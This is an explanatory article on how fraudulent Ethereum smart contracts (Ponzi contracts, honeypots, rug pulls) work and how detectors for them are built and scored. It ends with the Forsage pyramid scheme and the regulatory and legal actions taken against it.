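# Can code-writing AI agents be stopped from deploying fraudulent smart contracts?

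## Smart contracts, three kinds of fraud, and how a detector is scored

A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that holds money and pays it out by its own rules. Such programs run exchanges, loans, tokens and voting systems, and *SCDBench* (Qin, Song and Gervais, 2026) puts the value they hold at more than $160 billion. Some are made to defraud the people who pay in, and researchers have been building software to find these for about a decade. Humans used to write the contracts, but an AI agent, a language model with tools such as a code editor and a crypto wallet, can now write one and put it on a blockchain without asking anyone. Who could notice that the contract is fraudulent, and when, depends largely on what the blockchain shows the public and how early it does so.

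### From source code to a running contract

A blockchain is a database that many computers share. Everyone who joins the network can read its entries, according to *Introduction to Smart Contracts* in the manual for Solidity, the most common contract language. To change an entry, a user submits a transaction, a signed instruction that the network carries out either completely or not at all. On Ethereum, the largest blockchain for smart contracts, the entries belong to accounts. A person controls an account with a secret key. Opening one is free, and the ethereum.org guide *How to create an Ethereum account* describes the process in a few short steps, none of which is registration. Smart contracts are accounts controlled by code instead of a key holder. Each has an address, a balance, stored data and functions that other accounts can call.

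The ethereum.org page *Introduction to smart contracts* compares a smart contract to a vending machine, a comparison it borrows from Nick Szabo, who came up with the idea of smart contracts. The machine drops a snack once the customer has put in the right money and made a selection. No shop assistant is involved, so nobody can refuse a customer or give a refund.

Programmers write contracts in a language such as Solidity. A trained person can read this source code, but the Ethereum network cannot run it, so a compiler first translates it into bytecode, a long string of elementary instructions (opcodes). Deployment puts the bytecode on the blockchain. The programmer or their software sends a transaction that has no recipient and carries the bytecode as its payload. The network runs the payload, stores the result permanently as the code of a new contract, and gives that contract an address,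 all without anyone reviewing the code. The sender pays a much higher fee than for an ordinary payment.

The number of new contracts alone would make review hard. Ethereum averaged roughly 95,000 a day in the fourth quarter of 2025, based on the count in Coinspeaker's *Ethereum Deploys Record 8.7M Contracts in Q4 2025* (2025). The count came from the data firm Token Terminal, which put the total since Ethereum began at 91.7 million.

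After deployment nobody can edit the program at that address. But developers can split an application in two, according to ethereum.org's *Upgrading smart contracts*. Users deal with a proxy, a contract that keeps the data and forwards every call to a second contract containing the rules. Whoever controls the proxy can later point it at a contract with different rules, while the address users know stays the same. The service can therefore change even though the code of each contract cannot.

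Smart contracts have become harder to remove. In 2019, a contract could be destroyed if its code provided for it (Ferreira Torres, Steichen and State, *The Art of The Scam*). Since Ethereum's Cancun upgrade, the self-destruct instruction sends the contract's ether (Ethereum's currency) elsewhere but leaves the code in place, unless it runs in the same transaction that created the contract. A proposed change, *EIP-8246* (Bylica, 2026), would clean up a leftover of the old behaviour but keep that restriction. A contract's author can still include an off switch, such as a setting that makes every function fail, but no one else can add one later.

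### What the public can see

Anyone can inspect the bytecode of every contract and every transaction made with it. The person or company that deploys a contract doesn't have to be named, because the blockchain records only an account address. *Explainable Ponzi Schemes Detection on Ethereum* (2023) lists this anonymity among the attractions of smart contracts for swindlers, along with the finished program being "unmodifiable" and "unstoppable". Even so, Cernera, La Morgia and colleagues (2026), in *Pump-and-Dump meets Honeypot Tokens*, found links between token frauds that had looked unrelated by following money from one address to the next.

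The other optional item is the source code. A developer who wants users to read it can submit it for source verification to a block explorer, a website for looking up blockchain records, such as Etherscan, the best known. According to *Verifying smart contracts* on ethereum.org, the explorer compiles the submitted source with the same settings and compares the result with the bytecode at the contract's address. Compilation always gives the same output for the same input, so a match shows that the published source corresponds to the running program. The "Verified" label means only that they match, not that the program treats its users honestly, and many fraudulent contracts carry it.

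Qin and colleagues report that more than 99% of Ethereum contracts have no verified source. Some of those contracts contain little to read. When Qin and colleagues removed the duplicates from a random sample of 1,000,000, about a sixth of the rest were tiny proxies that do little except forward calls. Missing source is less common among heavily used contracts. Yang, Yaish and colleagues (2025), in *Insecurity Through Obscurity*, found that about 15% of the top 50,000 contracts by number of transactions were closed-source. Fraudulent tokens often come with source too. Cernera and colleagues collected 2,121 tokens that Telegram groups had promoted for quick profit, most of them traps, and could obtain source code for 64.9%. Sourcify (2026), an open verification service that covers many blockchains besides Ethereum, counted 38.5 million verified contracts in mid-2026, up from 11 million at the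 end of 2025.

When a contract's source code isn't available, someone has to work from the bytecode, which is slow. A decompiler tries to turn bytecode back into readable source. Qin and colleagues had several language models from spring 2026, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.3-Codex, decompile 600 real contracts, then ran the reconstructed programs on the same inputs as the originals. The best model got 42 of the 600 completely right. Much of its other output compiled and looked plausible but was wrong, which is arguably worse than an obvious failure for a buyer relying on it.

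### Tokens and the pools that trade them

Most of the money that ordinary buyers lose goes into tokens. A token is an asset that exists only as entries in a contract, which records who owns how many units and has functions for moving them. *ERC-20* (Vogelsteller and Buterin, 2015) defines a common interface so that wallets and exchanges can handle any token without custom work. It specifies which functions a token must offer and what each should do. These include `transfer` (send units to someone), `approve` (permit another account to move some of one's units) and `transferFrom` (use that permission).

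Nothing enforces the second part. The network runs whatever code the creator placed under the name `transfer`, and that code may move all of the units, some of them, or none. *TRAPHUNTER* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calls this an implicit trust model, in which users and exchanges assume that a token behaves like the widely audited standard versions because its functions have the same names.

Buyers get new tokens mainly from liquidity pools. A pool is a contract that holds reserves of two assets, say ether and the new token, and trades one for the other with anyone who turns up. On Uniswap, the model for most such exchanges, anyone can supply the reserves. In the common version the pool sets its price by a simple rule: the product of the two reserves must stay constant. If a trader adds an amount *a* to a reserve *x* and takes an amount *b* out of the other reserve *y*, then

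(*x* + *a*)(*y* − *b*) = *xy*.

Suppose a creator sets up a pool with 10 ether and 1,000 new tokens, so the product is 10,000. A buyer pays in 10 ether. The pool now has 20 ether and must hold 500 tokens to keep the product at 10,000, so the buyer receives the other 500 (ignoring fees). The buyer has paid 0.02 ether per token, and the next buyer will pay more.

Buying and selling a token both run the token's own code. When someone buys, the pool calls the token's `transfer` function. When someone sells, the exchange calls the token's `transferFrom` function. The token contract can therefore block sales even when the pool's code is not fraudulent.

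### Ponzi contracts, honeypots and rug pulls

A Ponzi contract pays earlier investors only with the deposits of later ones. *Security Analysis of Ponzi Schemes in Ethereum Smart Contracts* (2025) quotes an essentially equivalent definition of Ponzi schemes in general from the US Securities and Exchange Commission. The victims are the people who join late, since the scheme must collapse once too few newcomers arrive. *Dissecting Ponzi schemes on Ethereum* (2017) notes that many investors are fully aware of the fraud and that the schemes still attract large sums. The fraud is in the code, because the rule for sharing out new deposits is part of the program, and anyone able to read the program can find it, whatever the advertising promises.

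A honeypot contract is another fraud written into the code. It looks exploitable but keeps the money of anyone who tries to exploit it. As Ferreira Torres and colleagues describe it, the creator deploys a contract with an apparent flaw and some ether inside as bait. A visitor sends in the sum that seems necessary to drain the contract and gets nothing, and the creator then withdraws both the bait and the payment. The victim is a would-be thief who can read code well enough to spot the flaw but not the trap behind it.

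A honeypot token has little in common with a honeypot contract except the name. Ordinary buyers can buy the token but cannot sell it, while a few accounts belonging to the organisers trade freely. The victims are regular investors, most of whom never look at code. The token's contract blocks selling, although in some tokens the owner decides when the block applies, so the fraud also depends on the owner's conduct. Wu and colleagues place these tokens in a wider class they call trap tokens, which also includes contracts that let the owner destroy other people's tokens or raise trading fees at will.

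In a rug pull, the creators of a token take the buyers' money and abandon the token. They usually do this by withdrawing the pool's reserves. According to Uniswap's documentation, suppliers of reserves can redeem their share at any time. In the example above, the creator who put in 10 ether and 1,000 freshly made tokens can take out 20 ether and the remaining 500 tokens, leaving the buyer with 500 tokens and no pool to sell them to. Every contract involved has worked as designed, and an honest project may use identical code but leave its reserves in place. A program that examines only the code would therefore find nothing wrong, because the fraud is entirely in the creators' conduct. Some creators instead use a power in the token's code, such as issuing themselves unlimited new units.

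### Before deployment, before a purchase, after the money has moved

In 2017, *Dissecting Ponzi schemes on Ethereum* raised the question of whether such schemes could be recognised while they run, or possibly even before they start. A check for any of these frauds could happen at three moments, and different people are in a position to make it at each one.

Before deployment, the code exists only on the author's side. The network does not inspect it, so any check has to come from whoever supplies the author's tools: the company that runs the language model, the developer who gave an agent its wallet, or a launchpad (a service that creates tokens for its users, usually from a fixed template). A check at this point could prevent the whole loss, but less evidence is available than at any later stage because there are no transactions yet, and an author who expects to fail the check can use other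 tools.

Once a contract is on the blockchain, its bytecode is public, so anyone, including a buyer's wallet software, can examine it before the buyer makes a purchase. A code-based detector judges a contract from its source or bytecode alone. Tokens can be tested more directly with a simulated sale, in which software copies the current state of the blockchain, buys and then sells the token on the copy, and reports whether the sale went through. The tool that Cernera and colleagues released does this within seconds. Speed matters because there can be little time between deployment and purchase. In their data, 91.1% of the tokens that the Telegram groups promoted had been on the blockchain for less than 48 hours when the promotion began.

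Reputation is no substitute on that timescale. In July 2025, Etherscan listed 1,646,089 token contracts, of which only 2,147 had a reputation of "OK" or "Neutral", according to Wu and colleagues. They take this as a sign that many tokens are suspicious or unverified, but it seems at least as much a sign that almost nobody has rated them.

After money has moved, a transaction-based detector can work from payments and trades. These are better evidence, because a Ponzi contract that has spent a month paying old investors out of new deposits has left a record of doing so. But transactions are irreversible, so an alarm does not return anyone's money. How much a late alarm helps depends on the fraud. A Ponzi scheme needs a steady supply of newcomers, so even a late warning may spare most of the people who would have joined. If a token's promotion is over within hours, a warning the next day mostly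 helps investigators.

Rug pulls fit this scheme poorly because the fraud happens after the purchase, when the creator takes the reserves. A check before the purchase can show at most that the creator is able to take them, which is a risk but not yet a fraud.

### Precision, recall and the false-positive rate

Researchers score a detector by running it on contracts that people have already labeled as fraudulent or innocent. The table below uses invented counts for a test on 1,000 contracts.

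| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent contracts | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Innocent contracts | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

Precision is the share of alarms that are right, here 80 of 125, or 64%. Recall is the share of frauds that the detector catches, here 80 of 100, or 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of innocent contracts that it flags, here 45 of 900, or 5%. This rate is easily confused with the share of alarms that are wrong, which is 36% here. The gap between the two widens as frauds become rarer among the contracts tested.

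Plain accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, is 93.5% in this example. A detector that never raised an alarm would reach 90%, which is why accuracy tells a reader little when most contracts are innocent. Many papers give the F1 score instead, which combines precision *P* and recall *R*:

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*).

The F1 score for the table is about 71%. The formula pulls the score towards the lower of precision and recall. A detector that flagged all 1,000 contracts would have perfect recall and 10% precision, which average 55%, but its F1 score would be 18%. However, F1 gives missed frauds and false alarms fixed weights. A false alarm matters little to a buyer choosing among thousands of tokens, but it is serious for an honest developer whose launch it blocks.

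Published scores also depend on which contracts were tested. Wu and colleagues report an average precision of 81.8%, a recall of 85.4% and an F1 score of 83.5% for their detector on 269 contracts drawn from records of real exploits and backdoors. These scores measure how well the tool finds and classifies traps in bad contracts, but not how often it would flag an ordinary token. Ferreira Torres and colleagues instead ran their detector on existing Ethereum contracts, checked the flagged ones by hand and found that 87% were honeypots, which is the detector's precision. Its recall on those contracts can't be calculated because nobody has a complete list of the honeypots among them.

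## Detecting Ponzi contracts on Ethereum

A Ponzi contract contains its own payout rule, so the most direct way to find one is to read the code. Massimo Bartoletti and three colleagues at the University of Cagliari did this for *Dissecting Ponzi schemes on Ethereum*, which first appeared in 2017. They read contracts whose source code Etherscan had verified and identified 138 Ponzi contracts by hand, all shorter than 120 lines.

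They then compared bytecode to find copies without published source. They used the normalised Levenshtein distance, which counts the character changes needed to turn one string into another and scales the result from 0 (identical) to 1 (nothing in common). Two arbitrary Ethereum contracts are about 0.79 apart. The team found 55 contracts within 0.35 of a known Ponzi contract. They decompiled these, compared each with the scheme it resembled and kept 46, which brought the total to 184. They had counted 191 in the 2017 version of the paper, written when no suitable decompiler existed.

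The team also left out any contract too complicated to judge with certainty, even PonziUnlimited, which they call "blatantly a Ponzi scheme". This makes their list less likely to include legitimate contracts by mistake, but the list is skewed towards short, simple contracts and copies of them.

To get on the list, a contract had to meet four criteria:

1. It distributes money among investors by some rule.
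2. It receives money only from investors.
3. Each investor makes a profit if enough later investors pay in enough.
4. The later someone joins, the greater the risk of losing the investment.

A lottery doesn't meet the definition of a Ponzi scheme because an unlucky player can lose no matter how many people play afterwards. A bond doesn't meet it because the interest comes from the issuer's money. Most ERC-20 tokens don't meet it either, because their holders profit by selling on an exchange, not from a payout by the contract.

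PoWH3D is harder to classify. It issued a token, ran the market for it and charged a 10% fee on every trade, with much of the fee going to existing holders. Some people called it a Ponzi scheme, but Bartoletti and colleagues disagree because someone who buys late, when the price is low, does not necessarily run a greater risk than an early buyer. They also disregard advertising when they classify contracts, so a contract whose author openly presents it as a game of musical chairs can count as a Ponzi scheme just like one sold as an investment fund.

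### Who gets paid

*SourceP* (Lu, Cai and Yin, 2023) reports that 82% of the contracts on the list are chain-shaped, meaning they pay investors in order of arrival, each in full before the next gets anything.

Suppose such a contract promises to double every deposit and its owner keeps 10%. If 100 people each deposit 1 ETH (one unit of ether), the owner takes 10 ETH and 90 ETH remain for payouts. At 2 ETH per person, that pays the first 45 people. The other 55 people get nothing back, and the 55 ETH they lose equals the 45 ETH gained by the first 45 plus the owner's 10 ETH.

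Each deposit adds 0.9 ETH to the pot, and paying everyone up to position *k* takes 2*k* ETH. Investor *k* therefore gets paid once the number of deposits *n* satisfies

0.9*n* ≥ 2*k*, or *n* ≥ 2.22*k* (approximately).

| Position in the queue | Total deposits needed | People who must join afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 10 | 23 | 13 |
| 45 | 100 | 55 |
| 100 | 223 | 123 |

Growth doesn't improve the odds. If the scheme reaches 1,000 people, 450 of them double their money and 550 lose it.

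A real contract called Doubler2 offered the same terms, except that investors could deposit any amount of at least 1 ETH. It paid only 68 of its 210 investors, or 32%. Most deposits were between 1 and 5 ETH, but a few were as large as 50 ETH, and the contract had to pay back double each of those before it could pay anyone who had invested later.

The other three payout structures are rarer. In a tree-shaped scheme, a newcomer names an existing member as inviter, and the contract splits the deposit among the inviter, the inviter's inviter and so on up to the owner, with smaller shares further up. Nobody can calculate a member's returns in advance because they depend on how many people the member and their recruits bring in.

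A waterfall scheme pays earlier investors a fixed percentage of their deposits every time someone joins, always starting with the first investor. The creator of TreasureChest promised "a stable 6% profit instantly and forever". If everyone deposits 1 ETH, each new deposit covers only 16 payments of 0.06 ETH, so nobody after the 16th investor can expect to profit.

A handover scheme has one beneficiary at a time. Each newcomer pays the previous investor, and the entry price then rises. In Bartoletti and colleagues' example, the price starts at 0.1 ETH and doubles each time, so the eleventh newcomer must pay more than 100 ETH.

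Most of these frauds were small. According to the 2017 version of *Dissecting Ponzi schemes on Ethereum*, the 191 schemes took in a total of about $419,000 from 2,304 accounts, and 1,199 accounts received at least one payment.

### Counting instructions and payments

Millions of contracts are too many to read by hand, and most have no published source code. In 2018 Chen and colleagues proposed the first detector based on machine learning, which used two kinds of information, one of them the contract's code. According to *Security Analysis of Ponzi Schemes in Ethereum Smart Contracts*, they analyzed the code by splitting each contract's bytecode into opcodes and counting how often each opcode occurred. They then trained a classifier to use these counts to distinguish known Ponzi contracts from other contracts.

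The second kind of information was account features, which are statistics about a contract's payments. *Explainable Ponzi Schemes Detection on Ethereum* lists the ones that Chen and colleagues used, including the contract's balance, the number of deposits and payouts, the largest number of payments to any one participant, and the share of recipients who had paid in beforehand. That share should be high for a Ponzi contract, because there is no reason for it to pay anyone who hasn't invested.

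In Chen and colleagues' experiments, the opcode counts worked better than the account features, which reached an F1 score of only 44% on their own. In *Improving the Accuracy of Transaction-Based Ponzi Detection on Ethereum*, Huynh, Dau and colleagues (2023) rebuilt the account-based model from its description and got similar results, with 59% precision, 46% recall and an F1 score of 50%.

Opcode counts can help detect Ponzi contracts, which is a little surprising because they show which instructions a program contains, but not in what order it runs them or whose money it moves. A classifier can do well with them if the known Ponzi contracts resemble one another in incidental ways, for example because one programmer wrote several. Lu and colleagues object that such features are hard to interpret. An investor or honest developer who gets an alarm from an opcode classifier doesn't learn what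 the contract does wrong.

### Looking for the payout rule itself

*SADPonzi*, a tool from 2021, is closer to what Bartoletti and his colleagues did by hand. It needs only a contract's bytecode, not its source code or transactions. It uses symbolic execution, which runs a program on placeholders instead of actual values, to work out how the contract could send money to its investors. It then compares the result with patterns experts wrote for the four payout structures.

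On a labelled benchmark, SADPonzi reached 100% precision and 100% recall. Its developers also ran it on all 3.4 million contracts that people had deployed directly from their own accounts, and identified 835 Ponzi contracts. Victims had put more than $17 million into them.

The perfect score overstates how well SADPonzi detects Ponzi contracts in general. When Huynh and colleagues later cleaned up the same benchmark, 74 of the 79 remaining Ponzi contracts had one of the four structures for which the tool already had patterns. An expert must study each new structure and write a pattern for it, and SADPonzi's developers acknowledge that the tool may miss schemes that fit none of the existing patterns. When other researchers ran it on more recent contracts, its scores fell sharply.

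SADPonzi has a practical advantage over the opcode classifiers. When it flags a contract, it identifies the known rule by which the contract pays investors, so a person can check the result.

### Following the payments over time

Huynh and colleagues used a contract's transactions and ignored its code. They argued that the creator decides what is in the code, but most of the transactions come from other people. Nobody can alter or delete a transaction afterwards, and adding fake ones costs about $14 each, by the average they cite. They blamed the poor results of earlier transaction-based models on a lack of attention to time.

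DynamicPyramid, a chain-shaped scheme from 2016, is an example. Nearly all its activity fell within the first month. Its balance climbed as deposits came in, dropped abruptly when it paid an investor, and then climbed again. The non-Ponzi contract used for comparison had steadier traffic over a much longer life, and its balance had no such abrupt drops.

To capture these patterns, they started with the 1,395 labelled contracts in SADPonzi's benchmark. After removing those that had no transactions or lasted less than a day, they had 79 Ponzi contracts and 1,182 others. They divided each contract's life into intervals of 12, 24 or 48 hours and measured 43 quantities in each interval, such as the balance. They summarised how each quantity changed using 12 statistics, including the mean and a measure of spikiness. This gave 516 time-series features, to which they added 29 account features.

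The best model used 12-hour intervals and the 85 most useful features. It reached 79.5% precision, 87.6% recall and an F1 score of 83%, averaged over 50 runs. Each run used a fifth of the data for testing, which included only about 16 Ponzi contracts, so the scores from a single run would have been unreliable.

The paper stresses an improvement of 30 percentage points over Chen and colleagues' account features, but most of that gain doesn't come from the time series. With the same learning algorithm, going from their seven account features to 29 raised the F1 score from 50% to 76%, and adding the time series raised it to about 80%. The older models' main weakness seems to have been that they used too few statistics.

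### Source code and runtime behaviour

Lu and colleagues, by contrast, used only source code. Their detector, SourceP, first turns the code into a data-flow graph, in which each variable is a node and arrows show where its value comes from. In a chain-shaped scheme, for instance, arrows link the size of a payout to the size of an earlier deposit. SourceP then feeds the code and the graph to GraphCodeBERT, a language model already trained on a large collection of ordinary programs. Lu and colleagues trained this model further on labelled contracts.

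The dataset had 6,498 contracts, 318 of them Ponzi contracts. When the contracts were split randomly into training and test sets, SourceP reached 92% precision and 90% recall. It did about as well when trained on older contracts and tested on newer ones. Leaving out the graph in this second test lowered the F1 score from 92% to 85%.

SourceP can only examine contracts whose source code is available, which excludes the vast majority of contracts on Ethereum. This limitation matters less before deployment, because the contract's author has the source code and the provider of the author's tools may have it too.

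PonziGuard, which Liang and colleagues published in 2024, uses a third kind of evidence, a contract's behaviour while it runs. It represents that behaviour as a graph and classifies the graph. Liang and colleagues reported 805 Ponzi contracts on Ethereum's main network and found previously unknown ones among 10,000 recently deployed contracts. The total of 805 is close to SADPonzi's 835, but this does not confirm either number, because the two detectors may have flagged different contracts.

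### Detectors without labelled examples

Most work on detecting Ponzi contracts predates the current language models. SourceP and PonziGuard both had to be trained on contracts that people had labelled. In *Semantic Sleuth*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024) object that detectors such as PonziGuard need many labelled examples and perform poorly on schemes unlike those in their training data. Their alternative, PonziSleuth, was the first Ponzi detector built around a large language model. It needs no labelled training data because it draws on what the model learned about programs and Ponzi schemes in its general training.

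*Zero-Shot Detection of Bytecode-Level Ponzi Contract Using LLM* (2026) extends the idea to contracts without published source. Software first translates the bytecode into an intermediate form that is easier to analyse, then builds two graphs from it, one showing how data moves through the program and the other how funds move. A language model then judges whether the behaviour amounts to a Ponzi scheme. The preparation makes sense because Qin and colleagues found that language models rarely reconstruct a contract correctly from raw bytecode. Working out who pays whom is also much easier than reconstructing the complete program.

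Other recent work uses more established methods. In *MVCG-SPS*, Jiang and Tsai (2025) train a neural network on graphs that combine several views of the blockchain data, because they think existing methods often miss how varied those data are. *Security Analysis of Ponzi Schemes in Ethereum Smart Contracts* (2025) is closer to the original approach of reading contracts. It examines typical contracts of each payout structure, then uses simple scripts to look for common characteristics in 500 open-source contracts. *PonziLens+* (2025) extracts the meaningful actions from a contract's bytecode and displays them so that an analyst can see what the program does with investors' money and decide whether it is a Ponzi scheme.

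Even when a detector needs no labelled training data, researchers still need labelled contracts to measure how well it works. Bartoletti and his colleagues put their list online in 2017, and dozens of papers and forum posts discuss the contracts on it. A language model's training data may well include descriptions of Doubler2 or DynamicPyramid as a Ponzi scheme. A good score on those contracts would then partly reflect memorization. Contracts deployed after the model's training ended would make a fairer test, but someone would have to label them first.

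### How good are the labels?

Labelled Ponzi contracts are scarce. Huynh and colleagues had 79, and Lu and colleagues had 318. *Explainable Ponzi Schemes Detection on Ethereum* has one of the larger public collections, with 4,422 contracts, of which 673 are Ponzi schemes. This collection combines three earlier datasets, including those of Bartoletti's team and SADPonzi, so papers that appear to test detectors on different data may be using many of the same contracts.

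Many of those contracts are also near-copies. The Ponzi contracts in the 2017 version of *Dissecting Ponzi schemes on Ethereum* had an average bytecode distance of 0.54, against 0.79 for arbitrary contracts, and some differed only in the fee or the promised multiple. Bartoletti and his colleagues thought that either one programmer had written most of them or people had copied the first ones to appear on Etherscan. *Data-driven Smart Ponzi Scheme Detection* (2021) also reports that most new Ponzi contracts are modified versions of existing ones. If researchers split such a collection at random, a contract in the test set may have a near-copy in the training set. The detector can then score well by recognising copies, which is useful in practice but is weak evidence that it would detect a scheme written from scratch.

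The 191 schemes on the 2017 list are also old. Their creation peaked in April 2016, less than a year after Ethereum started. They were tiny by later standards. Lu and colleagues mention that Forsage, a later scheme, involved more than $300 million, roughly 700 times what all 191 took in together.

Researchers also don't quite agree on what counts as a Ponzi contract. Lu and colleagues describe newer schemes built on ERC-20 tokens, in which investors' returns come from a rising token price. Many of these would probably not meet the four criteria, because the contract itself doesn't distribute the money or a late buyer isn't always worse off. A detector trained on one definition will therefore appear to make mistakes on data labelled under the other.

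The choice of non-Ponzi contracts also matters. Huynh and colleagues could not reproduce the very high scores that Jung and colleagues reported for a transaction-based model in 2019. Their version reached an F1 score of about 69%, and SADPonzi's developers had got nearly the same result when they tried to reproduce the model. Jung and colleagues used a different set of 3,203 non-Ponzi addresses and did not explain in enough detail how they collected them. If those contracts were easier to tell apart from Ponzi schemes, that alone could account for the difference.

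Finally, Ponzi contracts are far more common in the test data than on the blockchain. They make up 15% of the merged collection of 4,422 contracts, 6% of Huynh and colleagues' dataset and 5% of Lu and colleagues', whereas SADPonzi flagged 835 of 3.4 million contracts, or about one in 4,000. Huynh and colleagues' best results imply a false-positive rate of roughly 1.5%. Across those 3.4 million contracts, that rate would produce about 51,000 false alarms and some 730 correct ones, or 70 false alarms for every Ponzi scheme detected. There would be fewer false alarms in practice, since many contracts have no transactions to analyse. But if a wallet displayed these warnings, most would still be wrong, and users would soon learn to ignore them.

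### How many people have to pay in first?

Even with better labels, transaction-based detectors can only flag a Ponzi contract after people have paid into it. An earlier alarm reduces the number of victims but cannot bring it to zero. Under the terms of the worked example, 55% of depositors are out of pocket whenever the scheme stops. If an alarm persuades everyone else to stay away, eleven people have lost money if it comes after 20 deposits, and 55 if it comes after 100.

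The published scores don't show how early these detectors could raise an alarm. Huynh and colleagues calculated their features over each contract's entire life. *Explainable Ponzi Schemes Detection on Ethereum* did the same, and its features include the length of that life and the percentage of days on which money came in. The results therefore indicate how well a model recognises a Ponzi scheme that has already ended. A model that sees only the first few days has less data and lacks one of the clearest signs, because new deposits have not yet dried up.

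Huynh and colleagues also discarded every contract that lasted less than a day, reasoning that such a short-lived Ponzi scheme had failed anyway. This is reasonable for most of these contracts. About three quarters of the openly advertised schemes in the 2017 version of *Dissecting Ponzi schemes on Ethereum* had a lifetime of zero days, and those generally attracted nobody.

But even schemes that survive longer can collect most of their money quickly. DynamicPyramid received its first transaction on 23 February 2016 and its last in November, but almost $60,000 of the $83,000 it collected arrived on one day, 11 March. ZeroPonzi took in about $51,000 from 46 accounts between 4 and 6 April 2016, then nothing more. A time-series detector using 12-hour intervals would have had about six data points by the time ZeroPonzi ended.

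A detector that works from code could have examined ZeroPonzi as soon as the contract was on the blockchain, or earlier if it had access to the source. PonziGuard found Ponzi contracts among recent deployments, which suggests that such early checks can catch new schemes. The main uncertainty is whether the detector will recognise an unfamiliar payout rule.

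## Forsage: what authorities could do about a deployed contract

Forsage was a pyramid scheme that ran on Ethereum from 31 January 2020. Its source code was public on Etherscan, and a regulator first warned against it five months later, without using any of the Ponzi detectors. It still took in about $340 million, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2023). The case is a good test of whether spotting a fraudulent contract is enough to stop it.

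### How Forsage paid out

In a pyramid scheme, participants profit almost entirely by recruiting others. Forsage resembled the tree-shaped Ponzi contracts, in which each newcomer's money goes to the people above. Kell, Yousaf and colleagues (2021), in *Forsage*, read the published source code but found it too confusing, and worked out the details by building a simulator to run the contract on a private network. The analysis took a professional research engineer several weeks, so publishing the code did little to help ordinary participants.

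To join, a participant paid at least 0.05 ETH, half into each of two payout systems called X3 and X4. Each system had 12 levels. The first level cost 0.025 ETH, and the price doubled at each level, reaching 51.2 ETH at the twelfth. Opening all 12 levels in one system cost 102.375 ETH.

In X3, participants recovered the price of a level by recruiting three people at that level. The contract then blocked the level, and they earned nothing more from it until they bought the next level. X4 required six recruits, but participants could occasionally receive a payment that would otherwise have gone to someone whose level was blocked. Promoters advertised "passive income", but only about 1% of transactions included one of these redirected payments.

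When a recruiter's level was blocked, the contract checked the recruiter's own recruiter, and so on upwards, until it found an account that could receive the money. If no other account could, the money went to the owner, who had all the levels for free and whose levels the contract never blocked.

By 14 January 2021, 1.04 million addresses had taken part in the original contract and sent it 721,000 ETH, worth about $226 million. Kell and colleagues found that 88% of these addresses had lost money, an average of 0.33 ETH each, while the 1,000 most successful addresses made half of all the profits. The owner's account gained 5,410 ETH. Total gains were about 266,000 ETH and total losses about 306,000 ETH. Transaction fees probably account for most of the difference, since 3.27 million transactions at the average fee of 0.0116 ETH come to about 38,000 ETH.

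Promoters used the properties of smart contracts as selling points. Kell and colleagues coded the claims in the ten most viewed English-language YouTube videos about Forsage. Four videos claimed that nobody could stop it, four that it was safe because the contract stored no funds, and three that it was scam-proof. Only one of the ten warned viewers that it was a scam. The first two claims were roughly right about the technology, since nobody could remove the contract and it passed every payment on immediately. But neither property protected participants from losing money to the people above them in the scheme.

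### What happened after the warnings

The Philippine securities regulator published its first warning about Forsage on 30 June 2020. The Manila Bulletin's *US SEC charges Forsage for investment scams* reports that the warning named Vladimir Okhotnikov as the man behind Forsage. In a video that August, another founder, Sergey Maslakov, called the warning "nonsense". The regulator ordered Forsage to stop in late September, and Forsage replied that the regulator had no jurisdiction over it.

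Use of the contract grew after the first warning. An average of 8,272 accounts that later joined Forsage appeared each day in June, rising to 10,798 a day in July. About 335,000 of these accounts, almost a third of the total, appeared in July. The contract took in $3.7 million on 1 August, its highest daily total. New accounts fell to 4,987 a day in August.

We can't attribute that fall to the warning, because other things could explain it. Kell and colleagues observed that traffic to the original contract declined as other versions became available. An unofficial copy had opened on Tron, another blockchain, on 25 July, and the founders launched their own Tron version on 6 September. Pyramid schemes also run short of recruits eventually. But the figures don't rule out an effect, because they cover the whole world and the warning addressed one country. Blockchain accounts carry no location,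 so nobody can separate the Filipino participants from the rest. Kell and colleagues conclude that public warnings had "little apparent effect", which seems fair for Forsage as a whole.

The September order didn't stop the founders from expanding either. In November 2020 and January 2021 they launched two more contracts, called xGold, which together took in $11.5 million in less than two months. Unlike the original, xGold had no published source code when Kell and colleagues wrote about it. The indictment alleges that the Ethereum version diverted investors' money to accounts the founders controlled, while the website promised that all of it went to members.

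On 22 March 2021, Montana became the first US state to act against Forsage when its securities commissioner ordered it to stop. By then the original contract was probably well past its peak. ForkLog, a crypto news site, cited a count of 728,711 ETH sent to Forsage by August 2022, only about 1% more than Kell and colleagues had counted 18 months earlier. The two counts may not cover the same transactions, and Kell and colleagues still ranked the contract among Ethereum's twenty busiest in spring 2021. But if the counts are roughly comparable, the contract lost most of its business while it was still fully operational. The newer versions may have drawn people away, and a rise in the price of ether made joining more expensive.

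### Suing and arresting the founders

US federal authorities took legal action against the people behind Forsage. On 1 August 2022, two and a half years after the launch, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, 2022) charged four founders and seven promoters over a scheme that it said had raised more than $300 million. Eight days later, Okhotnikov denied the charges in a YouTube video and said there were "no victims".

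The promoters were easier to reach than the founders. All the charged US promoters had settled by March 2023, according to *Default judgment granted against Forsage's Mikhail Sergeev* on BehindMLM, a blog that covers multi-level marketing. The founders were last known to be living in Russia, Georgia and Indonesia. The SEC won default judgments against three of them, Maslakov, Mikhail Sergeev and Olena Oblamska, because they never answered the complaint. The judgment against Sergeev barred him from crypto investment schemes and required him to give up his gains, but did not yet set the amount. Such a judgment is hard to collect from someone who stays abroad and keeps the money in a wallet only they control.

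On 22 February 2023, a federal grand jury in Oregon indicted all four founders for conspiracy to commit wire fraud, which carries up to 20 years in prison. According to the indictment, more than 80% of investors in the Ethereum program got back less ether than they had put in, and more than half never received a payment.

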